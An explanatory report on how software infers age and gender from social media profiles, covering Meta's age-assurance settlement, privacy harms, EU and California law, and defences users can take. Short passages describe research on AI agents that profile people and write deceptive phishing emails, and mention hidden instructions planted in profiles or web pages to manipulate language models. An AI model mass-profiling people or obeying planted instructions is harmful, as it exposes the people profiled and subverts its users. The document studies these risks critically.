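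Platforms have traditionally asked new users for their date of birth and accepted the answer. Age inference is a way to find people who lied. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI* that it can't prove anyone's age. Age verification, by contrast, checks a document or record.

US state officials don't always separate the two. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a case with 52 state and territorial attorneys general over harm to young people. The settlement uses "age assurance methods" as a general term and groups the methods by whether Meta or an outside company developed them. The main test of a method is therefore how often it is wrong, whatever evidence it uses.

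Meta described its methods in *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (May 2026). Its software searches biographies, posts, comments and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. That month Meta also announced visual analysis, which examines photographs and videos for signs of age and was available only in some countries at first.

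Ortutay quotes an earlier statement in which Meta gave "height or bone structure" as examples of these visual signs. In July Meta corrected its May post to state that the software uses no biometric data and doesn't identify the person pictured. According to the correction, the software recognises general visual patterns that suggest a photograph shows someone underage.

If Meta suspects someone is under 13, the minimum age for its services, it deactivates the account and will delete it unless the owner proves their age. If it suspects someone is 13 to 17, it gives them a Teen Account, which limits who can contact them and what they see.

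Meta first used the teen system on Instagram in the United States, Australia, Canada and the UK, and extended it to the EU and Brazil in May. On 9 November it announced a worldwide expansion on Instagram, with Facebook and later Threads to follow (Newzroom dot Africa's *Meta uses AI to place millions of teens in age-appropriate Instagram accounts* (2026)). Meta expects the expansion to affect millions more teenagers, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026).

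These systems use far more than profile metadata. Besides posts and comments, Meta considers what people like, who their friends are and when they log in. Ortutay's example is someone who is offline during school hours and so is probably of school age, though many nurses and bus drivers are offline then too. The digital rights group EFF (2026) suggests that Meta might also use the age of the account. A Facebook account more than 18 years old almost certainly belongs to an adult.

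Meta looks for text in other places besides the biography, which many people leave blank. It doesn't mention profile pictures separately, although it considers visual analysis especially useful for accounts where the text contains no clues. Meta doesn't say in its announcement how much the biography or the profile picture contributes.

The settlement also requires Meta to keep teenagers away from unsuitable accounts, including any whose profile name, picture or biography suggests sexual content, restricted goods or self-harm.

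Google's system for YouTube uses what people watch to tell adults from minors, Ortutay reports. The gaming platform Roblox asks people who want to chat to take a video selfie, and software estimates their age from it. This avoids the problem of borrowed profile pictures, since the person has to be in front of the camera.

### Adults taken for children

An adult whom Meta takes for a teenager will face the same limits as a real one. EFF lists those in the settlement:

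- no access to Facebook or Instagram from midnight to 6 am, except for messages
- no more than two hours a day across both, not counting long videos
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- filtered content, and no view of how many likes their own posts receive.

Users can relax these limits only by linking their account to a parent's. If Meta classified Marlene as a teenager, she would have to appeal or get a parent to join Facebook.

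The settlement requires Meta to offer a clear way to appeal, decide promptly and give a reason. Proving your age may mean handing over more personal information than the software used to guess it. For example, anyone who wants to change their stated age from under 18 to over 18 must already show Meta an identity document or have their face analysed by Yoti, an age-checking company. New users whose age isn't checked within 14 days will also get a Teen Account, even if they gave an adult birth date.

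Meta's May announcement contains no error rates for its age inference. The settlement sets limits, but only on the share of minors whom a method takes for adults:

| Age of the minor | Outside companies' methods, after one year | Meta's own methods, after one year | Meta's own methods, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 16 or 17 | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The agreement took effect on 27 August 2026, according to the advertising news site PPC Land, so the first limits apply from August 2027. They cover only users in the states and territories that signed. Minors who trick the software don't count towards the limits.

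EFF points out that the settlement doesn't limit how many adults Meta can misclassify as minors. Software that labelled everyone a minor would meet every target in the table. Meta has commercial reasons not to go that far, but the easiest way to miss fewer teenagers is to accept weaker evidence that someone is a minor, which means flagging more adults.

Even a low error rate could affect many adults because they greatly outnumber teenagers with false birth dates. Meta's announcement doesn't give the real figures, but suppose that 10,000 accounts have adult birth dates and 500 of them belong to teenagers. If the software finds 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 3% of the adults, it will flag 450 teenagers and 285 adults, so nearly four in ten of the people it restricts will be adults.

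Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director and now a critic of the company, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement's age section was "reasonably good" because it includes goals, measurement and independent testing. But the settlement is less strict than some state rules. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that New York counts inconclusive age checks as errors, while a Utah law that a court has blocked requires 95% accuracy overall. If Utah measured accuracy across all users, software that labelled everyone an adult would pass on a platform where 95% of users are adults.

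Roblox's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, said in 2025 that the company's face scans can estimate the age of people between about 5 and 25 to within one or two years, though Ortutay notes that some users have reported mistakes. An error of even one year could classify a 17-year-old as an adult.

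## How inference from profiles harms privacy

A guess about someone's gender or age can harm them in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Most of the evidence involves posts, contacts or company records as well as profiles, so it often shows that a harm is possible but not that a name and a picture are enough to cause it.

### Facts that people left out

Some people leave their age or gender off a profile because they don't want strangers to comment on it. Software that guesses these details creates a record of information the person never supplied. They usually don't know the record exists, so they can't correct it. Whoever holds the record can sell it or combine it with other data.

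Audiense creates such records from display names and profile pictures. X has assigned genders to users who never stated one, although it also uses their activity. However, nobody appears to have traced a specific harm to a gender or age that a company inferred from a profile alone.

Removing people's explicit statements about their demographics doesn't always keep that information private. Zaman and Garimella took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed the messages in which users stated their demographics. A language model could still infer demographics from the remaining messages, with F1 scores (weighted by group size) of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

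Profiles contain much less information than months of conversation. The Italian biographies, for example, were poor evidence of age once Lupo and colleagues had removed the stated ages.

### Lists of likely targets

Someone who wants to harass young women, groom children or defraud pensioners first has to find them. Even an inaccurate classifier can reduce millions of accounts to a useful list of likely targets.

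Suppose a fraudster has a million profiles, 50,000 of which belong to people over 65. A classifier finds 60% of these people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The resulting list contains 30,000 people over 65 and 47,500 younger people, so 39% are over 65, compared with 5% of the original million. A researcher would reject a classifier that is wrong about most of the people it flags, but a fraudster who sends automated messages loses almost nothing by contacting the wrong people.

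There appears to be no documented case of someone using a profile classifier to make a list for harassment, grooming, fraud or political targeting. Such cases would be hard to discover, because victims see the message but not the list. Alizadeh and colleagues warn that state-sponsored influence campaigns could misuse web-browsing models in this way.

The closest evidence concerns fraud. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents searched for public information about people and used it to write deceptive emails. The agents produced comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets, and recipients clicked the links about as often as those in emails written by human experts. The agents could use any information they found, so the result doesn't show how much an inferred age or gender would help a fraudster.

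### How much a guess helps to identify someone

An unnamed account holder belongs to an anonymity set, the group of people among whom nobody can tell which one runs the account. A clue shrinks this set, and the usual unit for measuring the reduction is the bit. One bit halves the set. If a clue fits a share *p* of the people in it, then

bits = log₂(1 ÷ *p*)

Suppose an anonymous account reveals waste at a council, and only the council's 8,000 employees could know the details. Half of them are women. If readers know for certain that the account holder is a woman, 4,000 candidates remain, so the clue provides 1 bit of information. The next table adds more invented clues and assumes they are unrelated to each other.

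| Clue | Share of employees it fits | Bits | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 4,000 |
| Is under 30 | 1 in 4 | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| Lives in a particular suburb | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 100 |
| Works in the libraries | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 5 |

Together, these clues leave only five people who could be the woman, though no single clue identifies her. Location and workplace rule out the most people, and gender reduces the remaining ten candidates to five.

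A guess is worth less than a known fact. If software says "woman" and is right 90% of the time for both genders, the searcher can't rule out the men, only treat them as less likely. When the guess is right, the probability of the correct gender rises from 50% to 90%, a gain of log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.85 bits. When it is wrong, that probability falls from 50% to 10%, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average gain is

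0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits

A guess that is 90% accurate provides about half as much information as the fact itself. One name classifier was 83% accurate on Twitter users in the #MeToo study, which lowers the information to 0.34 bits. Guesses about age provide an even smaller share of the information because they are wrong more often.

Bits from different clues can be added together only when the clues are unrelated. Suppose that 90% of the library staff are women, whatever their age or address. The other three clues still leave ten people, but about nine of them are women, so learning that the account holder is a woman removes only one candidate and gives 0.15 bits. Learning that the account holder is a man would give 3.3 bits and identify him. Gender is therefore a much stronger clue when it is unusual in the group, as with a man in a mostly female team.

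An inferred gender also repeats some of the information in the clues it came from. If the display name is "Susan", someone with a list of employees can search for that name, and the label "woman" adds nothing. The label helps mainly when it is inferred from something harder to look up, such as a hairstyle in a photograph, because other records contain gender.

Lermen and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. Date of birth contributes much more to this than gender does. Eighty years contain about 29,000 possible birth dates, so a full date provides nearly 15 bits of information if all dates are equally common. M3's four age brackets provide at most 2 bits. In a postcode area with 8,000 residents, an exact date of birth would leave very few candidates, while gender and an age bracket could easily leave 1,000.

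### Reused handles and revealing posts

Many people use the same handle on several sites, and a rare handle is a far stronger clue to someone's identity than gender. *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* estimates how rare a handle is from the order of its characters, using a model trained on 10 million handles from Google and eBay. The average handle carried more than 35 bits of information. Singling out one person among a billion takes about 30 bits, and at least three quarters of the handles in every collection reached that level.

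People who change their handle often choose a similar one. Researchers collected 10,000 pairs of handles from people who had listed several of their accounts on Google, mixed them with unrelated handles, and had software match the pairs. The software found 71% of them with few mistakes. People who list their accounts in public may care less about privacy than most, so the share could be lower for other people. The method doesn't work on someone who deliberately picks unrelated handles.

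Linking two accounts combines what each one shows, though it doesn't by itself reveal a name. A dating profile might give a date of birth, and a second profile might give a first name and city. The researchers suggest this as a possibility but had no data from dating or medical sites to test it.

Clues can also overlap. About 70% of the handles from Google profiles contained part of the owner's real name. Someone who already knows the name Susan Smith learns little from @susansmith84 except the digits. If a rare handle has already linked two accounts, a guess about gender adds almost nothing. A guess about age is more useful when the handle is common, such as @sarah2. If one account seems to belong to a teenager and the other to a woman of 60, that suggests they belong to different people.

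Posts can identify people who have hidden their name and handle. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, handles and links, and asked an AI agent to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

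These users were easier to identify than most anonymous people because they had not hidden who they were. The agent also used far more than profile metadata. In a separate test, the researchers tried to match people's comments in one film forum with their comments in others. At a precision of 90%, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts little is therefore much harder to identify in this way, even if their profile reveals their gender. The software could extract age and gender, among other features, from posts, but the main results don't show how much they contributed.

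### Monitoring by governments

The most detailed recent evidence of governments monitoring people through social media comes from the United States. Much of it concerns the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its immigration agency, ICE.

In January 2026, a court released files that DHS had compiled on five pro-Palestinian students. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial evidence reveals concerted effort to deport noncitizens for their political speech*, the files focus on the students' speech and associations. They also repeat unchecked allegations from Canary Mission, an anonymous pro-Israel group. Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case* reports that about ten analysts produced more than 100 reports on protesters, relying heavily on the group's website. In August, the judge in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio*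 (2026) ruled for plaintiffs challenging the laws the government had used to cancel students' visas. The harm in these cases was serious, but the analysts had a list of named people and didn't need to guess anyone's gender or age.

A government also doesn't need to guess who runs an account if it can order the platform to identify them. DHS can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) report that in September 2025 it sent Meta such subpoenas to identify the people running Instagram accounts that had posted about ICE raids in California. DHS withdrew the subpoenas before a judge could rule. DHS has sent hundreds of subpoenas to Google, Reddit, Discord and Meta, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics*.

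Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) describes ICE's five-year, $5.7 million contract for AI-driven monitoring of social media. In October 2025, DHS asked companies how they could research particular people for ICE, using social media and commercial databases to find details such as addresses, vehicles and associates (quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations*). Draft plans would also let contractors investigate targets' relatives and colleagues, according to NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*.

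ICE's *Statement of Objectives* is closer to the council example. In it, the agency asks a contractor to watch for threats against its staff and requires "full data aggregation". Common Dreams quotes a list of what the contractor should supply about people whose posts it flags, including a photograph, part of a name, part of a birth date, and a possible city, employer or school. Each of these could fit thousands of people, but a combination may fit only one. The list shows that the agency wants to combine partial clues, but not that anyone inferred them from a profile.

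Demographic guesses could also become a starting point for online searches about a person. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, is testing a tool called InquiryIQ that looks online for a person's aliases, employers and social media accounts after a possible facial match. Lacsina, citing WIRED, writes in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the tool can work with names, locations and demographic details. Clearview has not released it to police, and says humans would have to check the results.

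There appears to be no documented case of officials finding a critic, a migrant or a member of a minority through a guess about the person's gender or age based on a profile. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such cases could be kept secret. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies probably use AI to map relationships and identify targets, and that they do so almost entirely in secret.

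Surveillance can also affect people whom nobody is investigating. In a complaint published by EFF (2026), labour unions allege that noncitizens across the United States are deleting their accounts, making them private and avoiding protests that people might document online. The unions have yet to prove this, and the alleged fear is of government monitoring in general, not of inference from profiles.

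### Finding the individuals in a protest

Inferring which accounts belong to organisations can expose private individuals, even though the label seems impersonal. In a protest network, it can separate the charities, unions and newspapers from the individuals who support them. Those individuals may have a job or a visa to lose, whereas institutions often have lawyers and expect public attention.

A government could sort the accounts supporting a protest as researchers sorted the participants in #ILookLikeAnEngineer, and use the result to list the individuals involved. If 10,000 accounts took part, 3,500 of them organisations, and M3 made mistakes at its published rates, removing every account it flagged as an organisation would leave 7,084. About 90% of these would belong to people, and the list would include nearly 99% of the individuals who took part.

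No documented case of a government doing this is known. The closest is the dispute about subpoenas. According to *Lawsuit* (2026), a news report on a case that EFF brought in April, the alleged targets include individual users and community watch pages that monitor ICE. A watch page can look like an organisation but be run by one person, as "Save Elm Road Library" might be. A classifier that labels the page an organisation would leave that person off a list of individuals, but a subpoena to the platform can still reveal their name.

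### Exposing or misgendering trans people

Software can harm trans people by assigning them the wrong gender or by revealing that they are trans. There is better evidence for the first harm, since a survey by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found that X got gender wrong more often for LGBTQ+ users. However, X doesn't infer gender from profiles alone.

Someone could expose a trans woman who hasn't told her colleagues she is trans by connecting an old account under her former name with a newer one under her present name that has a similar handle. A company could also create evidence of her transition by classifying the same account repeatedly. If it classified the account as "man" in 2023 and "woman" in 2026, the change would suggest a transition that she never announced, although a new picture of somebody else could produce the same change.

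There appears to be no documented case of a profile classifier outing someone in this way. If one did, it would also make an anonymous person much easier to identify. Where one person in 200 is trans, knowing that an account holder is trans provides 7.6 bits of identifying information. Among the council's 8,000 employees, that would narrow the candidates to 40, whereas knowing only that the person is a woman would leave 4,000.

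### Acting on a wrong label

A wrong label does harm when someone acts on it, as when an age check restricts an adult's account. Name and face classifiers mislabel some groups more often than others. The best-documented decisions about individual accounts are platforms' age checks, which use much more information than the profile contains. There seems to be no well-documented case of serious harm from a wrong guess based on a profile alone.

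Privacy and accuracy can conflict when a model infers personal traits from chat histories. In Zaman and Garimella's tests, the model misclassified half of the women as men and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. It exposed people who fitted its stereotypes and misrepresented those who didn't. A more accurate model would misrepresent fewer people but expose more.

Wrong links between accounts may be more dangerous than wrong labels. Lacsina points out that an AI investigator could combine information about two different people into one convincing profile. If the software then uses age and gender to check the match, two women of about 40 with similar names would pass as the same person.

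### "Anyone can see that already"

Marlene chose to display her first name and grey hair on a profile that anyone can visit, and most people would quickly guess her gender and approximate age from them. If it is acceptable for a visitor to do this, it is hard to explain why it should be wrong for software, which is often worse at it. On this view, profile inference reveals nothing, and people who want privacy can use a nickname and a picture that doesn't show them.

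This argument is good for one visitor looking at one profile, but weaker for a million profiles. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Few people would pay for that much work, and this has protected people whose profiles were already public. At the price that Pipal and colleagues paid to run language models, labelling a million names would cost under $1,000.

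Recent work shows that AI agents can quickly remove that protection. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that researches people using sources anyone can query online. It matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and locations, at one eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese news report on the paper, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), puts the cost at $16 for the agent and almost $300 for the investigators.

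The same agent also shows what aggregating personal information can reveal. It wrote longer files on about 140 volunteers, and 89 of them read their own. According to 爱范儿, 80% found at least one item that shocked them, and 27% thought the file could seriously harm them or people close to them. One volunteer learned that the agent had found evidence of an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships, though each date was harmless by itself. Paleka and colleagues note that courts have recognised this problem. In 2014, the EU's highest court ordered Google to stop linking to an old newspaper notice about a man's debt, even though the notice was public.

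These results are about agents that search the whole web, and they would probably be almost as impressive if the agents ignored gender and age. They support the view that public facts can become harmful when combined, but they don't show that profile inference contributes much to the harm.

The other reply draws on contextual integrity, a theory Chen and colleagues use. It judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which people share it. Marlene may have chosen her photograph for friends from the choir. If a fraudster puts it into a list of older women, the same photograph has reached a different recipient on different terms.

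People seem to make their profiles with particular audiences in mind. Zhong and colleagues examined the profiles of 116,998 people and trained software to recognise which network a picture or biography came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the software scored between 0.66 and 0.83 for pictures, depending on the network, and similarly for biographies. People who dress for LinkedIn and wear sunglasses on Facebook are adapting to what each audience expects, though this doesn't prove they would object to software guessing their age.

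Chen and colleagues also analysed 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had combined public information about students. Many commenters felt helpless, even though much of the information was already public. The commenters chose to respond to an upsetting case, so their reaction doesn't show how most people feel.

The objection still holds in many ordinary situations. A reader who assumes that Susan is a woman hasn't invaded her privacy, and neither has a researcher who estimates the share of women in a large group and keeps no individual labels. For someone with a clear portrait and a traditional first name, a gender label reveals almost nothing new. The objection is much weaker for someone who has already tried to conceal such details by using a nickname and a picture of a cat. Software that infers their age from the style of the picture and the wording of the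 biography is guessing something they tried to keep private. The objection fails completely when the guess is wrong, because the false label was never on the profile.

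## What the law, platforms and users can do

Suppose a firm in Dublin copies a million public profiles, runs a classifier on them and sells lists of accounts by inferred gender and age. Marlene is on its list of women aged 40 or over. EU law doesn't clearly forbid this business. It gives Marlene several rights against the firm, but she can't use most of them until she finds out that the list exists.

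### Whether a guess is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. In 2017 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that this includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. The label "woman, 40 or over" is therefore Marlene's personal data once the firm attaches it to her account, even if the label is wrong.

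The GDPR would still apply if the firm left out her name. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, people are identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to be able to single them out, and the handle @marlene_k71 leads to one account. A statement that 52% of the million accounts belong to women would be anonymous, but classifying each account to produce that figure would still fall under the GDPR.

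In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The member states kept the existing definition of personal data in their negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position in late October, so the change was still a proposal.

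### What the firm may do with it

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as their interests, behaviour or economic situation. Gender and age aren't among the examples, but the list is open-ended. The firm's work is probably profiling, since the firm predicts these traits so that its customers can predict what people will buy.

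Profiling is legal if the firm has a legal basis. Alizadeh and colleagues list user consent among the GDPR's requirements for profiling, but consent is only one of six possible bases. The firm would probably rely on another, its "legitimate interests", which it must balance against Marlene's interests and rights. Under the GDPR's preamble, direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, but what people can reasonably expect also matters. Marlene has never heard of the firm, so she probably wouldn't expect it to profile her.

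The closest precedents favour the person being profiled. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI for building its facial recognition database from photographs on the web, including a Dutch fine of €30.5 million in 2024. However, Clearview uses faces to identify people, which is subject to stricter rules, so these decisions don't settle whether a firm may sell guesses about age.

The firm must also tell Marlene about the profiling within a reasonable time, unless this would take disproportionate effort. The preamble mentions research and archives as cases where that exception may apply, and a company that makes money from the list has a weaker claim to it.

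Once Marlene knows, she can object. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to object to processing of personal data* that a company must stop profiling someone for direct marketing as soon as it receives their objection. For other purposes, the firm could continue if it showed compelling reasons. She can also have wrong data corrected, but to correct a wrong age she would have to tell the firm her real one. Asking it to erase the record makes more sense, though the firm's customers may already have copied the list.

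None of this applies to a private individual who guesses a stranger's age out of curiosity, because the GDPR excludes purely personal activity.

### When a guess becomes sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A company can't use special category data on the basis of its legitimate interests alone. It needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent.

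An inferred gender label can help to reveal a sensitive trait. Suppose an account's biography mentions "my wife Kate" and a firm labels the account's owner a woman. Anyone who sees both can infer her sexual orientation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this kind of deduction in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online with the names of spouses and partners. Readers could work out someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself.

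The GDPR protects data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" sexual orientation, and this difference in wording could mean that only direct statements about orientation count. The Court rejected the distinction because it would weaken the protection, and held that publishing data liable to reveal someone's orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the information revealed need not be correct.

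It isn't clear how far this reasoning extends. Many surnames suggest an ethnic origin, so a very broad reading would make almost any list of names sensitive. A list of women over 40 is probably not sensitive just because some of them mention a wife. The firm would face much greater legal risk if it sorted people by such clues.

### Organisations and the people behind them

The GDPR protects people and not companies, so a list of limited companies with their names and contact details falls outside it. However, an account that a classifier labels "organisation" may still be covered. If Pete of Pete's Plumbing is a sole trader, for example, information about the business is also information about him. In the Lithuanian case, the Court confirmed that information about a named person remains personal data even if it comes from their professional life. A firm that treated every account labelled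 "organisation" as exempt would therefore break the rules when it handled Pete's data, and probably also the data of the person who runs "Save Elm Road Library".

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of biometric categorisation, the sorting of people into groups by physical or behavioural features such as their faces. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life, a list that does not include gender or age.

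Whether the ban applies also depends on the type of evidence. Sorting people by their clothing or social media activity is not biometric categorisation, so the definition excludes a classifier that guesses gender from a football shirt but probably includes one that measures a face. The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly, so a photograph counts only if software processes it in a way that can identify someone.

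The next table applies these rules to different products that the Dublin firm could sell.

| Product | GDPR | Ban on biometric categorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts by gender and age, inferred from names | Ordinary personal data | Doesn't apply |
| Accounts by gender and age, inferred from faces | Usually ordinary personal data | Doesn't apply |
| Accounts by sexual orientation, inferred from biographies | Special category | Doesn't apply |
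| Accounts by sexual orientation, inferred from faces | Special category | Applies |
| Names and contact details of limited companies | Outside the GDPR | Doesn't apply |

A separate ban covers the untargeted scraping of facial images to build facial recognition databases. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a company that collects millions of photos from social media without consent. The Dublin firm could avoid this ban if it classified each picture and didn't build a facial recognition tool. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

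### Advertising to minors, and California

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, so it wouldn't apply directly to a firm that only sells lists, but it would affect customers who used a list to advertise. Article 28 bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to people they are reasonably certain are minors. Article 26 bans adverts based on profiling with special categories of data, whatever the person's age. An advertiser could still use the list of women over 40, as long as the list was lawful.

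If the firm did business in California, the California Consumer Privacy Act could also apply. The Act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to know what a business has inferred about them, even if it drew the inference from public information.

However, the Act excludes information that people have made available to the general public, and this exclusion became broader in 2023. The exclusion probably covers Marlene's display name and picture. The firm might argue that it also covers the label, but she never published her age bracket, and the attorney general's reasoning suggests that the label is new information.

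Californians can tell a business to stop selling their personal information. If the business knows that someone is under 16, or wilfully disregards their age, it needs permission before selling that person's information. A firm that sold a list of "girls under 16" would find it hard to claim that it didn't know their ages.

California's Delete Act lets residents use a single system to ask all registered data brokers to delete their information, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. This could be more useful than a right to object to one firm, because people don't need to know who has classified them. But the system identifies people by details such as their email address and phone number, so a broker that has only social media handles may not be able to find the right record.

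### Platform rules and access limits

Platforms can forbid some inferences in their terms. X's developer policy has long banned inferring sensitive characteristics such as health, political affiliation, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Like the AI Act's list, the policy has left out gender and age.

A platform's terms of service mainly bind people who have agreed to them. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't prohibit Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public data while logged out. Platforms therefore also use technical limits and charge for bulk access.

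Such limits make large-scale profiling slower and more expensive, but they also hinder research. Alizadeh and colleagues describe how free access to large collections of posts has given way to fees, shortened feeds and complete shutdowns, which make it harder to repeat earlier studies or test new methods. This also affects privacy, because without a suitable sample, outsiders can't check whether a classifier mislabels women with darker skin or accounts with few posts.

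The limits may also deter university researchers, who have to follow the terms, but not fraudsters, who can use fake accounts or an illegal copy of the data. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing this access.

### Restricting what AI models will infer

A language model that browses the web can look up profiles without the user paying for bulk access. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore recommend that AI providers block profile inference in products for the general public, keep it available under controlled conditions for verified research, and limit its use to applications with ethical approval.

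This measure would stop the easiest form of misuse, in which someone pastes handles into a chatbot and asks for ages. None of the tested models refused such requests. The measure would do less against a determined user, who could collect the profiles separately and run a model on their own computer. Llama-3-8B-Web, one of the tested models, is freely available. It did badly, but anyone can also download M3, and open models have improved a great deal since the test.

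A provider would also have to decide what counts as profile inference. If a user asks for help writing a polite reply to Marlene, the model may guess her gender and write "Dear Ms K." even though the user didn't ask for it. Blocking every such guess would make models awkward to use, but a rule that blocked only explicit questions would be easy to get around. Limiting how many people a user can classify would fit the harm better, because the danger comes mostly from long lists.

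Verification raises a fairness problem too. A university can easily show that an ethics board has approved a project, but a journalist investigating discriminatory adverts may not have one. The proposal doesn't specify who would decide such cases.

### Research ethics

Researchers rarely ask for consent from everyone they classify, and they couldn't do so for a million accounts. Ethics boards often waive consent if the data is public and the risk is small. Alizadeh and colleagues relied on such a waiver for their survey accounts, although the participants had agreed to the original study and volunteered their handles.

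One study that guessed participants' age and gender argues that it created no new information, because they had already stated both. This is a good defence of a test with known answers, but it doesn't cover a study that labels millions of people who have stated neither. The study also points out that X's terms allow it to train AI models on public posts, but this doesn't show what users would accept.

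The co-author who owned the survey data ran the models and gave the others a file with hashed handles. Hashing turns each handle into a string of characters that nobody can directly reverse. The paper calls the file fully anonymised, which may be too strong. If the researchers used a standard hash without a secret key, anyone with the file could hash a long list of known handles and look for matches. Under the GDPR, data is still personal if someone could use additional information to link it to a person.

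It is safer for researchers to withhold individual labels and publish their code, error rates and group totals, which are enough for most readers. Group totals can still reveal how an individual was labelled. If a study reports that 41 women took part in a local protest, and a later version reports 40 after one named account asked for removal, a reader can infer that the software had labelled that account a woman. Rounding the totals and leaving out very small groups would reduce this risk.

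### What users can change

Making an account private gives users limited protection against inference. On X, it hides their posts but leaves their display name, handle, biography and picture visible, so they have to change those fields to make inference harder.

| Field | Useful change | What can still give the person away |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Use initials or a neutral nickname | The same first name in the handle |
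| Handle | Choose one unrelated to other accounts, without a name or birth year | The account's permanent number, which doesn't change |
| Biography | Remove pronouns, family roles, school years and "retired" | Hobbies and writing style |
| Picture | Use one without a face | The choice of subject, such as a football shirt |

The display name reveals the most about gender, so someone called Susan does little to hide hers by deleting her biography and picture. Age is easier to hide because names reveal much less about it.

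Changing one profile field often isn't enough, because the others contain similar evidence. M3 could infer gender fairly well from either the text or the picture. The accounts a user follows may also be a clue. Half of the synthetic accounts in the experiment followed 25 others, including news outlets, musicians and sports stars. OpenAI's models tended to infer gender and age more accurately for these accounts, although the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

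A false clue can do more than a missing one. Suppose that Susan's name makes "woman" 20 times as likely as "man", that her portrait makes it 30 times as likely, and that software simply multiplies these odds:

| Profile | Odds of "woman" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Susan", with her portrait | 600 to 1 | 99.8% |
| "S.", with her portrait | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| "Steve", with her portrait | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

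(The numbers are invented, and "Steve" makes "man" 20 times as likely.) A simple name lookup would label the last profile "man", while M3 or a language model might rely mainly on the portrait. Apparently no one has published a test of how well deliberately misleading names work on whole profiles.

Researchers have tested altered pictures more thoroughly. Imgrund and colleagues used invisible pixel changes against age estimates, and a tool called Fawkes, released in 2020, altered photographs to protect people from facial recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later showed that newer recognition models could overcome Fawkes's protection. Users couldn't strengthen the protection on photographs that others had already copied. Fawkes was designed to protect identity, not gender or age, but altered pictures would have the same weakness against a better age classifier.

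Users could also include instructions for language models in their profiles, for example by writing in their biography that any AI should answer "unknown". Alizadeh and colleagues cite evidence that hidden instructions on web pages can manipulate models, but note that nobody has properly tested this on models that look up profiles. Criminals also use such instructions, so developers have strong reasons to make models ignore them.

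All these defences have drawbacks. If Marlene becomes "M." with a picture of a marrow, her old colleagues may not find her, and a freelancer who did the same could lose customers. Facebook also requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life. The work falls mostly on people who already face harassment, such as trans people and women with public jobs, while those who profit from the lists have to do nothing. These defences may still be worthwhile for someone in immediate danger, but they are a poor substitute for stopping the firm.

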